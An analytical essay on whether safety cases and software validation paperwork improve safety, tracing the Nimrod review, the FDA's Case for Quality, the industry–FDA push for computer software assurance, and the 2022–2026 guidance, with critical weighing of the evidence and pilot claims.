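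Rae and David Provan developed a broader account in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They distinguish "safety work", the activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which means preventing injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. A critical blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, sets out their four kinds of safety work. Social work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace. The critic objects that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these activities.

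This theory implies that an organisation may keep up an activity that prevents no injuries, as long as it satisfies a client or regulator or reassures the staff. That would help explain how capable people could spend four years on the Nimrod safety case. It also raises an awkward question for regulators about what evidence inspectors have that pressure on management systems changes conditions on the front line. Provan and Rae discussed this question in a session recorded in Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*.

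Some field evidence supports the theory. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), Provan, Rae and Dekker studied safety professionals in their organisations. They found that the professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that making physical changes was organisationally difficult for them. The professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. The study is better evidence about daily practice than an accident report, since nobody chose the setting because of a disaster. It does not show whether the neglected physical work would have prevented injuries.

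The explanations overlap, but they imply different remedies. If Kelly is right that skilled critics are scarce, training reviewers and involving them early should help a good deal. If Power is right, adding another layer of review may help less, because it may just create another set of records. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose signature made the file look more trustworthy without adding any scrutiny. Rae and Alexander's idea suggests the simpler precaution of asking, before an analysis starts, what result would make anyone think the system less safe.

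### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave blamed the way the parties had carried out the Nimrod safety case. He believed that if they had prepared it with proper skill and care, they would have found and dealt with the fire risk, and XV230 would not have been lost. He still called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech.

The file gives this some support. The compilers had already listed H73, crews knew that the duct ran in flight, and maintenance records showed the leaks. A competent team needed only to follow up what it had written down. But to deal with the hazard, the ministry would also have had to pay for modifications or restrict flying, at a time when it was cutting costs. Haddon-Cave's conclusion is therefore plausible but a little stronger than the evidence supports.

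Supporters say that a good safety case forces people to find hazards, because an author who has to supply evidence for a claim will notice when there isn't any. The Office for Nuclear Regulation makes this argument, and says a safety case is mainly meant to give the operator the information needed to run a plant safely, and only secondarily to convince the regulator. Lord Cullen took a similar view after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. He wanted the operator to demonstrate safety "to itself", because fixed rules could not anticipate every installation.

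Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The nuclear regulator's answer is to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow for an author with a deadline and a client.

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research on whether they are worth the effort compared with other safety work. The main earlier review of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues work at York, where much of the method was developed, so they had no obvious reason to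 play down its benefits. They add that most safety activities also lack good evidence of this kind, and that some engineers think detailed mandatory standards would be a better use of the money. In health care, Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested using safety cases to set out risks rather than as a regulatory tool for demonstrating acceptable safety.

A rough calculation shows why direct evidence is so scarce. Suppose a fleet averages one catastrophic accident every 50 years and safety cases halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 years of fleet operation in each group, enough to expect about 46 accidents without safety cases and 23 with them. The groups would also have to be alike in other respects, and firms rarely publish their safety cases.

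Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to watch how engineers produce safety cases, and then test competing explanations of how the work affects decisions. They doubt that any safety case has no effect. Even a useless one costs money that could have paid for other safety work, and it may leave the engineers who wrote it believing they have made the system safer.

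## The FDA and industry diagnosis of validation, 2011 to 2021

In October 2011, two years after the Nimrod review, the FDA published *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, which explained why firms that followed the agency's rules did not always make good devices. The report covered manufacturing in general. Criticism turned to software validation about four years later, when device company executives named it as a major reason they were getting too little value from new technology.

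### The 2011 report

According to *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (Newberger, 2011), the FDA interviewed quality experts inside and outside the agency and held blinded interviews with device makers. It also searched its recall and adverse event databases, as well as articles, conference material and press reports.

The FDA found that reports of serious adverse events had grown 8% a year faster than the industry since 2001. Industry revenue doubled from $73.6 billion in 2001 to $147.6 billion in 2009 (Akre, 2011, in *FDA*), or about 9% a year, so serious reports must have grown by roughly 17% a year. Recalls rose more slowly, from 540 in 2003 to 763 in 2009. According to Infection Control Today's *FDA Cites Gaps in Medical Device Quality* (2011), the FDA attributed more than half of all recalls to failures in device design and manufacturing process control.

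Newberger objected that the FDA had not adjusted these figures for the number of devices in use, though the agency said it should consider doing so. The FDA had also been pressing firms to report more events, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. For both reasons, the figures cannot show that devices were getting worse.

The interviews are more useful for understanding the paperwork. Firms said they often had to put compliance ahead of quality, because a compliance failure was more likely to bring a Form 483 or a warning letter. They complained that investigators and district offices interpreted the same rules differently. They also said they were penalized for making a device safer, because the FDA often wanted them to update or recall the devices they had already sold.

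Virtually all the device makers the FDA surveyed blamed the agency at least in part, according to FDAnews' *Industry* (2011). Regulated firms have an obvious reason to blame their regulator, but the FDA accepted some of the blame, listing "specific aspects of the agency's regulatory approach" among the obstacles to better quality. The argument that firms spend first on what an inspector will notice earlier rested on incentives alone, and the interviews therefore give it some direct support.

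### Case for Quality

The FDA launched a programme called Case for Quality in the same year. The agency treats compliance as a baseline and looks for further practices that improve devices (FDA, *Case for Quality*). Matlis (2016), an industry analyst, quoted Jeff Shuren, who directed the FDA's device centre, as saying that one manufacturer "can meet FDA requirements and still make a poor quality device", while another might break some rules and make a good one.

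By 2014 the agency's own inspection data gave it another reason to change. In *Update on FDA Medical Device Quality Initiatives*, Silverman (2014), then the device centre's compliance director, reported that investigators kept finding the same problems in large numbers year after year. Silverman counted 157 inspections in 2008 with problems serious enough to call for official action, and 260 in 2013. Some of the rise came from the FDA carrying out more inspections.

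Silverman also worried that, with a deadline for answering a Form 483, firms might hurry to fix every item on the list without looking for the underlying cause, according to Citeline's *Root Cause Analysis A Key Element Of FDA's 'Case For Quality'*. A firm could then send a prompt, complete reply without doing the investigation that the reply was supposed to describe.

The FDA tried several alternatives. In one pilot, investigators visited up to five makers of battery-powered implants, concentrated on what affected device quality, and ranked the items on the Form 483 by priority. *FDA Case for Quality* (Speer, Vicenty and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger pilot, which ran through 2018. Outside appraisers interviewed the people who did the work and reviewed some documents, but did not collect them. The firm received the detailed findings, and the FDA saw only a summary. In return for participation,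 the agency waived routine inspections and cut its review of some manufacturing changes from 30 days to five.

This arrangement gave firms less reason to hide their weaknesses, since the regulator never saw the frankest record. The habit persisted at first, though. When the FDA asked the first participants which quality measures mattered to them, many named compliance measures they thought the agency wanted to hear. The FDA also admitted only firms with a good compliance record, so the pilot is weak evidence of how worse firms would have behaved.

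### The joint team

Francisco Vicenty, who managed Case for Quality, said the FDA had also found that device makers invested little in automation. When the agency asked why, firms cited computer system validation (CSV), the practice of documenting that software used in regulated manufacturing does what it is intended to do. Vicenty said validation cost up to twice as much as the basic system in many cases. Axendia, Matlis's research firm, put it at 1 to 1.5 times the cost of implementation, according to MedTech Intelligence.

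High validation costs can make a factory less safe if it keeps a worse process to avoid them. A firm that tracks complaints on paper has no software to validate, but its staff may take months to notice a pattern that a cheap program would have shown in a day. The FDA wanted firms to use such programs.

Members of the later joint team told BioPharm International (2022) that executives at a 2015 round table had called computer system validation (CSV) a major barrier. Siemens, which sells factory software, organised the round table. The team seems to have started work in about 2016, judging by the law firm King & Spalding's count of roughly six years of deliberation and collaboration before the FDA issued draft guidance in September 2022.

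In November 2019 the team listed 23 current members from 14 organisations. Most worked for manufacturers such as Baxter, Boston Scientific, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic. Three worked for Siemens and one for Compliance Group, a consultancy. Vicenty was the only current member from the FDA, although John Murray, another FDA official, had served earlier.

At first the team planned to change the regulation as well as the guidance. Plans to amend 820.70(i), the paragraph that required firms to validate production software, were presented at an event at Medtronic's headquarters in May 2018. Later that year Vicenty said the FDA had chosen to write guidance, because nothing in the regulation stopped firms from working differently.

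### The November 2019 presentation

The Industry–FDA CSV Team made its fullest public case in a 2019 set of slides, *Removing Barriers To Technology Adoption*. It argued that computer system validation (CSV) focused on creating compliance records, and that firms which "validated" everything could miss the areas of highest risk. It proposed Computer Software Assurance (CSA), under which a firm would put more effort into testing, match the rigour of the work to the risk, and count checks that its supplier or a later production step already provided.

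The team quoted complaints from unnamed manufacturers. One said its approach was risk-based, but that "everything is high risk". Another had considered an inexpensive data analysis tool but gave up because of the cost of validating it. A third said CSV took four times as long as the analysis it was for. Testers have to record and explain every departure from the expected result, called a deviation, and another complaint was that most deviations "are documentation errors, not Software bugs".

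The team said firms held factory software to older, more burdensome guidance because they feared a Form 483, and blamed this fear on earlier FDA investigations and outside consultants. This gives some support to the suspicion raised earlier that consultants spread the most cautious reading of the rules, though the team gave no examples.

Firms still feared enforcement after much of it had stopped. Walsh and Lenz (2018) reported in *Medical Device Enforcement and Quality Report* that the FDA sent device firms 213 warning letters in fiscal year 2012 and only 32 in fiscal year 2018. Silverman counted only 122 for calendar year 2012, so the two totals must use different definitions, but the fall is large on either count. Investigators issue Form 483s much more often than the agency sends warning letters, so firms still had something to worry about. A quality manager who remembered 2012 might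 also have had little reason to expect the decline to last.

The team also said that firms were slow to install software updates and security patches because each one set off another round of validation. The FDA's recall data from the 1990s showed that testing changes is sensible, but delaying a patch is also risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patch has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that revalidation would catch, and that each month without the patch carries a 0.5% chance of an equally serious break-in. Revalidation is worth the wait if it takes one month, but if it takes four, the firm runs a risk of about 2% to avoid a 1% risk.

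### Boston Scientific's 1,196 test cases

The most striking example in the presentation came from Boston Scientific, which was replacing the software it used to manage the calibration and maintenance of its equipment. The team described how the company had validated its existing calibration system:

- Staff wrote 1,196 test cases.
- They completed two dry runs, or rehearsals.
- They corrected more than 200 errors in the test protocols.
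- They carried out one formal test run.
- They found no defects.

The team concluded that nobody had applied critical thinking and that there must be a better way.

The 200 corrections are good evidence of wasted effort. Boston Scientific's staff corrected about one error for every six test cases they wrote, and each correction improved the instructions without changing the software. The team also said that staff had tested every feature the same way. But in a calibration system, a function that stops workers from using an overdue gauge needs much harder testing than one that sets the layout of a report.

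The absence of defects is much weaker evidence, because the software may have been good. If the chance of a serious fault was 10% before testing, and the 1,196 cases would have caught such a fault nine times in ten, a clean result cuts that chance to about 1%. If the cases resembled the row of 120s in the oven spreadsheet and would have caught the fault one time in ten, the chance is still about 9%.

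The company could have told these two situations apart by putting known faults into a copy of the system and counting how many the tests caught. The team reported no such trial and gave no defect count for the replacement system. It said only that it intended to rely more on the vendor's work, evaluate risk and streamline the testing. The example therefore shows that the procedure was expensive, but it doesn't show that a cheaper one finds as many faults.

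### Two different figures of 80%

People who write about CSV often repeat that 80% of something is paperwork. There are two such figures, and they measure different things.

The first concerns time. The team showed a chart in which firms spent 80% of their validation time on documents and 20% on testing, and another with the proportions reversed under CSA. It did not say which firms it had measured or how. Members of the team had presented the same split that April in the slides *FDA and Industry Collaboration on Computer Software Assurance (CSA)* (Moussally, Spiegler and colleagues, 2019), both for the industry as a whole and for Vericel, a company that took part in the pilots. The figures are round and were reused for different subjects, so they look more like an illustration than a measurement.

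The second concerns problems found during testing. In the April slides, Vericel said that 80% of the issues in an earlier project, a production scheduling system, were with the test scripts. McDowall, the validation specialist who criticised one-size-fits-all procedures, later attributed 80% of test problems across the industry to the tester or the test instructions. He presented this as one reason the FDA had singled out CSV by 2015, but gave no source for the figure.

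A high share of script errors is also ambiguous. Suppose testers log 50 problems, 40 caused by bad scripts and ten by the software. If the supplier had fixed five of the software faults before delivery, the testers would have logged 45 problems, and the share due to scripts would have been 89% instead of 80%, even though the scripts were no worse. The number of software faults the tests found and the number they missed would be a better measure of the quality of the testing.

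### What the pilots measured

Firms in the pilots reported large savings. The table gives some of the results in the two sets of slides from 2019.

| Pilot | Reported result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vericel | 90% fewer script issues and over 50% less time and money spent on validation | Compares two different systems |
| ICU Medical | 60% lower spending on validation testing, and the old method found 50% fewer system issues | No counts of issues or details of the comparison |
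| Gilead Sciences | 36%, or $423,000, saved across six systems | Estimates effort in retrospect, and does not count faults |
| A production management system | Formal checks of its configuration cut from ten days to one | Informal checks replaced much of the formal work |

Testers who write fewer scripts will almost certainly make fewer script errors. The drop saves staff a good deal of tedious work, but it is not evidence that they catch more faults. In the last pilot in the table, the team claimed a 90% reduction but added that staff now did 90% of the work through memos and ad hoc testing. Some of the work had apparently moved out of the formal category and still took time.

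ICU Medical came closest to measuring what matters, since it counted problems in the system itself. If the new method found twice as many as the old one, that would be an impressive result. But the company seems to have calculated its figures loosely. It said the old method produced 95% more script and tester errors, and also that the new method reduced them by 95%. Both cannot be true of the same comparison, because if the old method produced 95% more errors, switching to the new one would reduce them by only 49%.

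The manufacturers had an interest in lighter rules, and Siemens had a commercial interest in them. It advertised a session on the coming guidance by citing the savings that Zoll LifeVest, which makes wearable defibrillators, had achieved on applications such as Camstar, a Siemens product. None of the pilots had a control group or measured harm to patients. The team also chose which successes to present, and would have had little reason to show a pilot that went badly.

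Several firms cited a favourable audit as evidence that the new approach worked. Such an audit could reassure nervous companies that the approach was safe to adopt, which was part of the team's purpose. But it is weak evidence of better testing, since auditors had presumably approved many of the old files too.

The projected savings were modest for a large company. The team estimated that a $10 billion firm with 100 systems would save $1.62 million a year, or about 0.016% of $10 billion, by cutting the work on each test script from 14 hours to two. If the estimate is right, the patches firms delayed and the tools they never bought were a stronger argument for change, but the pilots did not measure the value of either.

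Vicenty gave a more encouraging account in a webinar transcribed in USDM Life Sciences' *What does the computer software assurance approach mean for regulated life sciences*. He said the pilots had revealed no case where the new approach added risk, and that firms often found errors the traditional methods would have missed. He was well placed to know and, unlike the vendors, had nothing to sell. But he was promoting his own programme, and he gave no counts, so outsiders could not check how hard anyone had looked for added risk.

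The evidence that CSV involved a lot of wasted paperwork is fairly good, because manufacturers, an FDA official and McDowall, a strong critic of the project, all described it. There is much less evidence that CSA finds more faults.

### Who said it

The harshest criticism of CSV came from the joint team's slides and from talks by agency staff, though writers often attribute it to the FDA. In a webinar hosted by Siemens, Vicenty said that testing "isn't about generating work or evidence for an auditor". *An Interview with Francisco (Cisco) Vicenty* (Matlis, 2018), which drew on that webinar, attributes the barrier mainly to the agency's own lack of clarity about what it expected.

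The agency's formal statements were much milder. In a webinar on the 2022 draft, the FDA said a risk-based approach "would better focus manufacturers' assurance activities to help ensure product quality". The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), the final version, says only that manufacturers wanted clearer expectations and a more agile way of validating software, not that firms had been producing files for inspectors while neglecting to test.

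The difference matters because staff talks do not bind the agency or its investigators. Formal guidance doesn't strictly bind them either, but a firm can show it to an investigator and expect the investigator to consider it, whereas a conference slide would carry much less weight.

### McDowall's objection

McDowall argued in September 2021 that the project was unnecessary. The FDA had already told firms in its 2002 guidance to match their work to the risk, European rules were similar, and an industry guide had explained in 2008 how to rely on a supplier's testing. Drug companies in particular had failed to use this freedom. LIMSforum's *CSV to CSA* similarly describes CSA as essentially the risk-based approach that the FDA promoted in 2003.

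In one of his examples, a company had set passwords to expire after 90 days, and its test script ran from November to February because the tester had to wait for one to expire. McDowall thought the test showed only that a computer can count. If the function failed, staff would soon notice, and a password that lasted an extra day would put no product at risk. No regulation required the test, and the company could have ruled it out with a few minutes' thought.

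He also warned against trusting suppliers too easily. Before relying on a supplier's testing, a firm should spend at least a day examining how the supplier develops software, and trace two or three requirements through the process. A questionnaire that the supplier fills in and the quality department files away would not be enough. This is a serious concern for CSA because a firm could cut its own testing because of a form that nobody had checked.

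McDowall also objected to the procedure. The FDA had promised draft guidance since 2018 but published nothing, while officials and pilot companies explained at conferences how to apply CSA. He called this "regulation by presentation and publication". Normally the agency issues a draft, invites comments and then publishes a final version. Its 1997 publication of the rule on electronic records contained three pages of regulation and 35 pages of comments and replies. With CSA, nobody outside the project could tell whether the speakers were reporting the FDA's position accurately or adding to it.

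Vicenty gave the best reply. He agreed with McDowall about the rules, saying in the USDM webinar, "There is nothing in regulations that says you cannot do this right now." But he had said so at many conferences and met a lot of resistance. Audience members told him they were pretty sure the FDA did not want this, although he was there to speak for the FDA.

If firms would not believe an FDA official, a passage in guidance from 2002 was unlikely to change what they did. They had been free to do less for years, but they doubted that an investigator would agree. New guidance with worked examples could ease that doubt, even if it allowed nothing new. Vicenty said the agency was also training its investigators, and that firms could ask the agency's digital health centre to help settle a dispute during an audit.

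This answers McDowall's claim that CSA was unnecessary, but strengthens his complaint about procedure. If firms did not trust informal assurances, more conference talks were unlikely to persuade them. The joint team seems to have agreed. It reported "significant hesitation" among manufacturers after more than two years of promoting its ideas, and ended its November 2019 presentation by asking the FDA to release the draft for public comment.

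The draft took almost three more years to appear. Sampson, writing on a Siemens blog, had hoped to see it by the end of 2018. The FDA then planned to release it in 2019, and Vicenty later gave a target of September 2020. The agency issued it on 13 September 2022, a year after McDowall's article.

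## The Computer Software Assurance guidance, 2022 to 2026

The FDA took comments on its draft for 60 days and published the final text almost three years later, on 24 September 2025. It reissued the guidance on 3 February 2026, the day after a new quality regulation for device makers took effect. The FDA lists the February version as final, in place of the September one.

### Advice on a legal duty

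The guidance is advice. The FDA explains that "should" in such documents marks a recommendation, and that a firm may use a different approach if it still meets the law. The duty to validate comes from the regulation, and the guidance did not change that duty.

In September 2025 that duty still came from 21 CFR 820.70(i), the short paragraph from 1996, and the FDA promised in a footnote to update the guidance once the new regulation applied. The new regulation removed the paragraph and requires firms to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. Firms must still validate production and quality system software for its intended use under the standard, and the FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar.

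Paragraph 820.70(i) did not mention risk, whereas ISO 13485 requires firms to validate software in proportion to the risk of using it. A firm that does little to validate a low-risk function can now cite a binding rule as well as the FDA's guidance. The same rule counts against a firm that barely tests a dangerous function.

At a webinar on the draft in October 2022, a participant asked the FDA whether a firm could receive a Form 483 because its team had played down a risk. Vicenty answered that the agency enforces the regulation, not the guidance, so any observation would have to be based on the regulation. He said firms were the experts on their own processes and could explain their risk judgments. A firm that follows the guidance could therefore still receive a Form 483.

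Another participant saw a conflict between unscripted testing, in which nobody writes out the steps beforehand, and paragraph 820.70(i), which required validation under an "established protocol". Vicenty replied that firms had a lot of flexibility over what counted as a protocol, and that a tester would still set objectives and keep a record. A cautious quality manager might have wanted a firmer answer, but the phrase was removed along with the paragraph in February 2026.

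### Intended use and process risk

The method has four steps. A firm identifies what it uses each function for, judges the risk if the function fails, chooses its assurance activities, and writes the record.

The FDA counts software as part of production or the quality system if it does that work directly, such as by controlling a machine or keeping a quality record, or if it supports the work, such as by running test scripts. Firms must validate both kinds, though supporting software usually takes less effort. The same cloud service needs validation if it stores quality records but may need none if it stores only other production data.

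A firm can make these decisions separately for each function. At Boston Scientific, by contrast, staff had tested every feature of the calibration system in the same way. One of the FDA's examples is a purchased program for handling nonconformances, which are products or events that fail to meet requirements. The manufacturer evaluates the vendor and then considers three parts of the program:

- Opening a nonconformance record does not pose a high risk, because staff also separate and label the affected product.
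- The electronic signature does not pose one either, since a failure would break record-keeping rules without endangering anyone.
- The program also asks staff whether they need to correct or remove product that has already left the factory. If that prompt fails, faulty devices may stay in use, so the risk is high.

The manufacturer writes a detailed test script for the prompt, checks the ways the prompt could fail, and repeats the tests in different scenarios. It tests the other two parts more lightly, without scripts.

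A function has high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Typical cases are software that maintains a temperature essential to a device's safety, accepts or rejects products with little human review, or produces instructions that patients need. Logging complaints and collecting data for later review are generally not high-risk. The oven spreadsheet described earlier would probably be high-risk if staff released batches based only on its result.

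The FDA wants firms to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones such as a power cut. In the 2022 draft, the FDA argued that production software does not fail "in a probabilistic manner", so nobody could estimate the chance of failure from past data. The agency later dropped that argument but kept the rule. The rule suits a mistake in a formula, which gives the wrong answer every time the conditions that trigger it arise. It also spares firms from inventing probabilities like the one the Nimrod assessors assigned to fuel leaks.

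The agency also narrowed the high-risk class slightly. The draft included software that controls conditions essential to "device safety or quality", but the 2026 version refers only to safety.

### The same software with and without a human check

Two of the FDA's examples concern an enterprise resource planning system, which firms use to manage orders and stock. In both, the software orders materials and has them delivered to the production line. In the first, a qualified person checks the materials before use. A mix-up would still be a quality problem, but the person should reject the wrong material, so the manufacturer rates the process risk as intermediate, which counts as not high. In the second, the software also checks the materials. Wrong material could go straight into a device, so the manufacturer rates the function as high-risk and scales its testing to the harm a patient could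 suffer.

Both manufacturers count work they have already done, such as evaluating the vendor and configuring the system, toward assurance. The manufacturer without a human check has also done assurance work on the barcode scanners and the database that identifies materials.

The lower rating is justified only if the person's check works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software sends the wrong material once in 1,000 deliveries. If the person catches 95% of these mistakes, wrong material reaches production once in 20,000 deliveries. If the person has seen so few mistakes that they only glance at the label and catch half, it gets through once in 2,000. A manufacturer that relies on the check should have some evidence that it works, but the FDA assumes in its example that it does. The Nimrod assessors made a fire look less likely in much the same way, by counting safeguards that were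 faulty or did not exist.

For devices that need the FDA's approval before sale, the rating also affects what a firm has to report. A manufacturer should submit a 30-day notice for a software change that could foreseeably compromise safety, but it may be able to leave other changes for a periodic report, usually annual. Firms therefore have a reason to prefer a low rating, which can reduce testing and let them avoid the 30-day notice.

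### Choosing tests and taking credit for other work

In scripted testing, the tester follows recorded test cases. In unscripted testing, nobody prescribes the tester's actions in advance. The FDA describes three kinds of unscripted testing:

- In scenario testing, the tester works through sequences of interactions between the software and its users or other systems.
- In error guessing, the tester picks tests from knowledge of past failures or of how such software tends to go wrong.
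- In exploratory testing, the tester designs each test in the light of earlier results and looks for unexpected behaviour.

The engineer who typed two readings of 90 into the oven spreadsheet was guessing errors.

For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted tests or a mix of scripted and unscripted ones, and for other functions it suggests unscripted tests. The current version adds that firms can depart from this, because unscripted testing may suit a high-risk function better and automating a script may be efficient for a low-risk one. In one example, a manufacturer uses an automated script to check who can access a project-management program, partly so it can rerun the script after later changes. This flexibility is sensible because a script covers only the situations its author thought of.

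A firm can also test less if something else would catch a failure, or if someone has already shown that the software works. It can rely on later inspection of the product, monitoring of the process, error reports from software in use, or the vendor's own testing. The FDA says the vendor's work may be all the assurance a firm needs for some lower-risk functions. When a participant at the webinar asked whether there was a minimum set of assurance activities, Vicenty said there was not.

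The firm has to evaluate the vendor before relying on it. The firm can visit the vendor, review its certificates, or read its documents on software development, testing and security. It can also check how the software protects data. If a visit isn't feasible, the FDA lets firms combine other sources of information instead.

This approach should help with the updates that firms had been slow to install. In the FDA's example of a program that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor sends the manufacturer a summary of every automatic update, with the tests and their results. The manufacturer assesses how the changes affect its use of the program, does the testing warranted by the risk, and records the assessment and the testing.

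### What each kind of test leaves on file

Vicenty stressed at the webinar that unscripted tests still need to be documented. For every kind of test, the FDA recommends recording the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, any problems and how the firm dealt with them, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, the tester's name and the date. A second person should review and approve the record when appropriate. The rest of the record depends on the kind of test.

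| Kind of test | What the firm prepares first | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, robust | Objectives, step-by-step cases and expected results | Detailed report, with a result for every case |
| Scripted, limited | A few step-by-step cases with expected results, and a note of the unscripted tests used alongside them | Summary of the testing, with a result for every case |
| Scenario | No test plan | Summary of the features and functions tested, and of the testing |
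| Error guessing | No test plan | Summary of the failure modes tested, and of the testing |
| Exploratory | Broad objectives, with pass and fail criteria for each | Summary of the objectives tested, and of the testing |

The FDA changed some of these recommendations after the draft. It originally recommended that an independent person approve every scripted test plan, and now recommends this only when appropriate. But it now recommends that exploratory testers set pass and fail criteria for each objective in advance, which makes a failure harder to explain away.

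The agency prefers system logs and audit trails to paper and screenshots. Using them saves work, and a log can also be better evidence than a signed statement because it may record what the tester entered. An ordinary spreadsheet may not keep such a log, so the tester would have to write the inputs down.

These recommendations are weakest on what a firm records when an unscripted test succeeds. The FDA asks for details of failures but only a summary of successful tests. In error guessing, the summary has to name the failure modes the tester tried, so someone who typed twelve readings of 120 into the oven spreadsheet would have little to write, and a reader might notice. In scenario testing, the same person could write that the spreadsheet had calculated the average correctly, and a reader couldn't tell how weak the test had been.

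### Three versions of one spreadsheet

The FDA works through one record in full. A manufacturer has built a spreadsheet to collect and graph data on nonconformances, and uses it only for monitoring. Separate controls and inspections keep faulty product from leaving the factory, so a wrong graph should not lead to harm, and the manufacturer decides that the spreadsheet does not pose a high process risk. The tester then explores whether users can work with the analyses correctly, with these results:

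- Create a new analysis: passed.
- Read data from the required source: passed.
- Update the data: failed because of an input error, then passed on a repeat test.
- Delete data: passed.
- Check that all calculated fields update correctly: passed, apart from the problem found during the update.

The tester had accidentally typed text into a field that needed a number, and the row immediately showed an error. The manufacturer concluded that the spreadsheet was acceptable because users would see such a mistake at once. It still restricted the field to numbers and repeated the testing, and the updated spreadsheet passed. The record ends with the date 9 July 2025 and the name of a fictional tester, Jane Smith.

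The Industry–FDA CSV Team had shown a shorter version of this record in November 2019. In it, the tester created, updated and deleted analyses, saw that the calculated fields updated correctly, and wrote "No errors observed". The team said the new record took one page and one hour, compared with 25 pages and five days for the old approach. It also said, without giving evidence, that product quality was "equivalent or better". The team called the spreadsheet a high-risk function but rated the risk to patients as low, which would have left a firm unsure how much testing to do.

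The failed input and the new rule first appeared in the FDA's 2022 draft, but the tester there did not record a test of the rule. The repeat test is an improvement because a late change can introduce a new fault, as the agency's recall data from the 1990s showed.

The published example does much better than the 2019 one on the questions set out at the start. The test could produce a bad result, and when it did, the manufacturer changed the spreadsheet. By including a failure in its example record, the FDA may also reassure firms that worry about showing investigators records that include failures.

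The example is still weak on arithmetic. Jane Smith recorded that the calculated fields updated correctly, but she gave no inputs or expected values, so a reader cannot tell whether she checked the results or only saw the numbers change. If a formula left out the last two rows, its result would still change when someone edited an earlier row. Checking one total by hand would have taken a few minutes and added a line or two to the record. The FDA may have thought this unnecessary for a low-risk spreadsheet, but firms will probably copy the example for spreadsheets that matter more.

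### What the FDA declined to change

Some readers thought the draft contained little new. A practitioner's blog post, *Computer Software Assurance Draft* (2022), called it a "calm down people" letter from the agency and pointed out that GAMP and other approaches had included the same steps for years. McDowall had objected to the project on similar grounds a year earlier.

Commenters generally welcomed the flexible approach, according to *Industry seeks clarity, ICH Q9 alignment in FDA's device production software guidance* (Craven, 2022). The biotechnology company 23andMe called it an improvement on "historically rigid and non-value added approaches". But it wanted the FDA to say that methods such as unscripted testing fulfil the duty to validate, rather than just "help to fulfill" it. The current version still uses "helping to fulfill", so nervous firms did not get that assurance.

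The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), which publishes GAMP, asked the FDA to exempt the tools that firms use to manage software throughout its life. ISPE thought requiring firms to "validate" these tools could discourage their use and raise costs without improving safety. The FDA still required validation of software used in a supporting role, but partly met the request in its examples. A programmer's debugging tool falls outside the rules if it is not part of the finished system, and the FDA recommends a "least-burdensome" approach to a tool that simulates heavy network use.

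The European Compliance Academy had a more basic objection. It held that validation covers the process, the procedures and the staff as well as the software, and it feared that firms would misread the guidance and suffer a "control loss". The oven spreadsheet's average raised the same problem. The FDA's method gives some protection because it starts with the intended use, but a firm could still describe that use in a sentence and go straight to testing the buttons. The Academy also wanted the agency to revise the whole of its 2002 guidance, but the FDA replaced only one section.

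The FDA said it had responded to comments by adding definitions, updating its examples of testing, and applying the method to more types of software. It also added references to its cybersecurity guidance, a subject that Boston Scientific and others had raised. But Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency did not adopt the suggestions to bring the text closer to similar guidance elsewhere. The FDA also kept "computer software assurance" in the title despite complaints that the term could confuse people.

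### Drug makers and Europe's Annex 11

The guidance applies only to devices. The FDA's drug centre was consulted on it but did not issue it, and drug makers follow a different regulation. When two participants at the 2022 webinar asked whether they could use it for medicines, FDA staff said the guidance addressed the device rule. Vicenty added that he believed other guidance and standards with similar principles already covered drug manufacturing.

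Drug makers therefore have no equivalent document to show an FDA investigator, although the FDA recommended a risk-based approach to electronic records in 2003. Medidata, a technology company, had asked the FDA to clarify whether the guidance applied beyond devices and to specify that computer software assurance was not replacing computer system validation. The European Compliance Academy opposed wider use, warning that methods borrowed from less strictly regulated industries had led to disasters in more strictly regulated ones. A company that makes both drugs and devices may decide that it is simpler to use one cautious procedure for everything.

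Regulators are revising Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which sets the rules for drug makers' computer systems. The EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published a draft on 7 July 2025, along with a revised chapter on documentation and a new annex on artificial intelligence, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). *Annex 11 Draft* (2025) reported that comments closed on 7 October and that the regulators planned to publish final versions from 2026.

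The work may take longer than that. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but still had to review them in detail. The group expected to finish that review over the summer, presumably of 2026. In the European inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028, most deadlines for revising the guide fall in the last quarter of 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.

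### Signs of uptake

In September 2022, the month the draft guidance came out, KPMG and a conference organiser surveyed 163 life sciences workers who knew about validation. In KPMG's *Shifting from compliance to quality* (2022), 25% said their organisation had a robust CSA programme and 37% said it had one in progress for the next three years. Another 10% had no plans, 5% had not heard of the guidance, and 23% did not answer.

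These figures probably overstate how much had changed. KPMG sells help with the transition, and it asked whether organisations had programmes, which is easier to answer than whether their testing had improved. Its conversations with firms suggested that many were not yet fully practising the approach. The survey results also cast doubt on a common claim about costs. KPMG wrote that validation typically takes at least 40 to 50% of a programme's budget, but only 38% of its respondents said they spent at least a quarter of project money on it.

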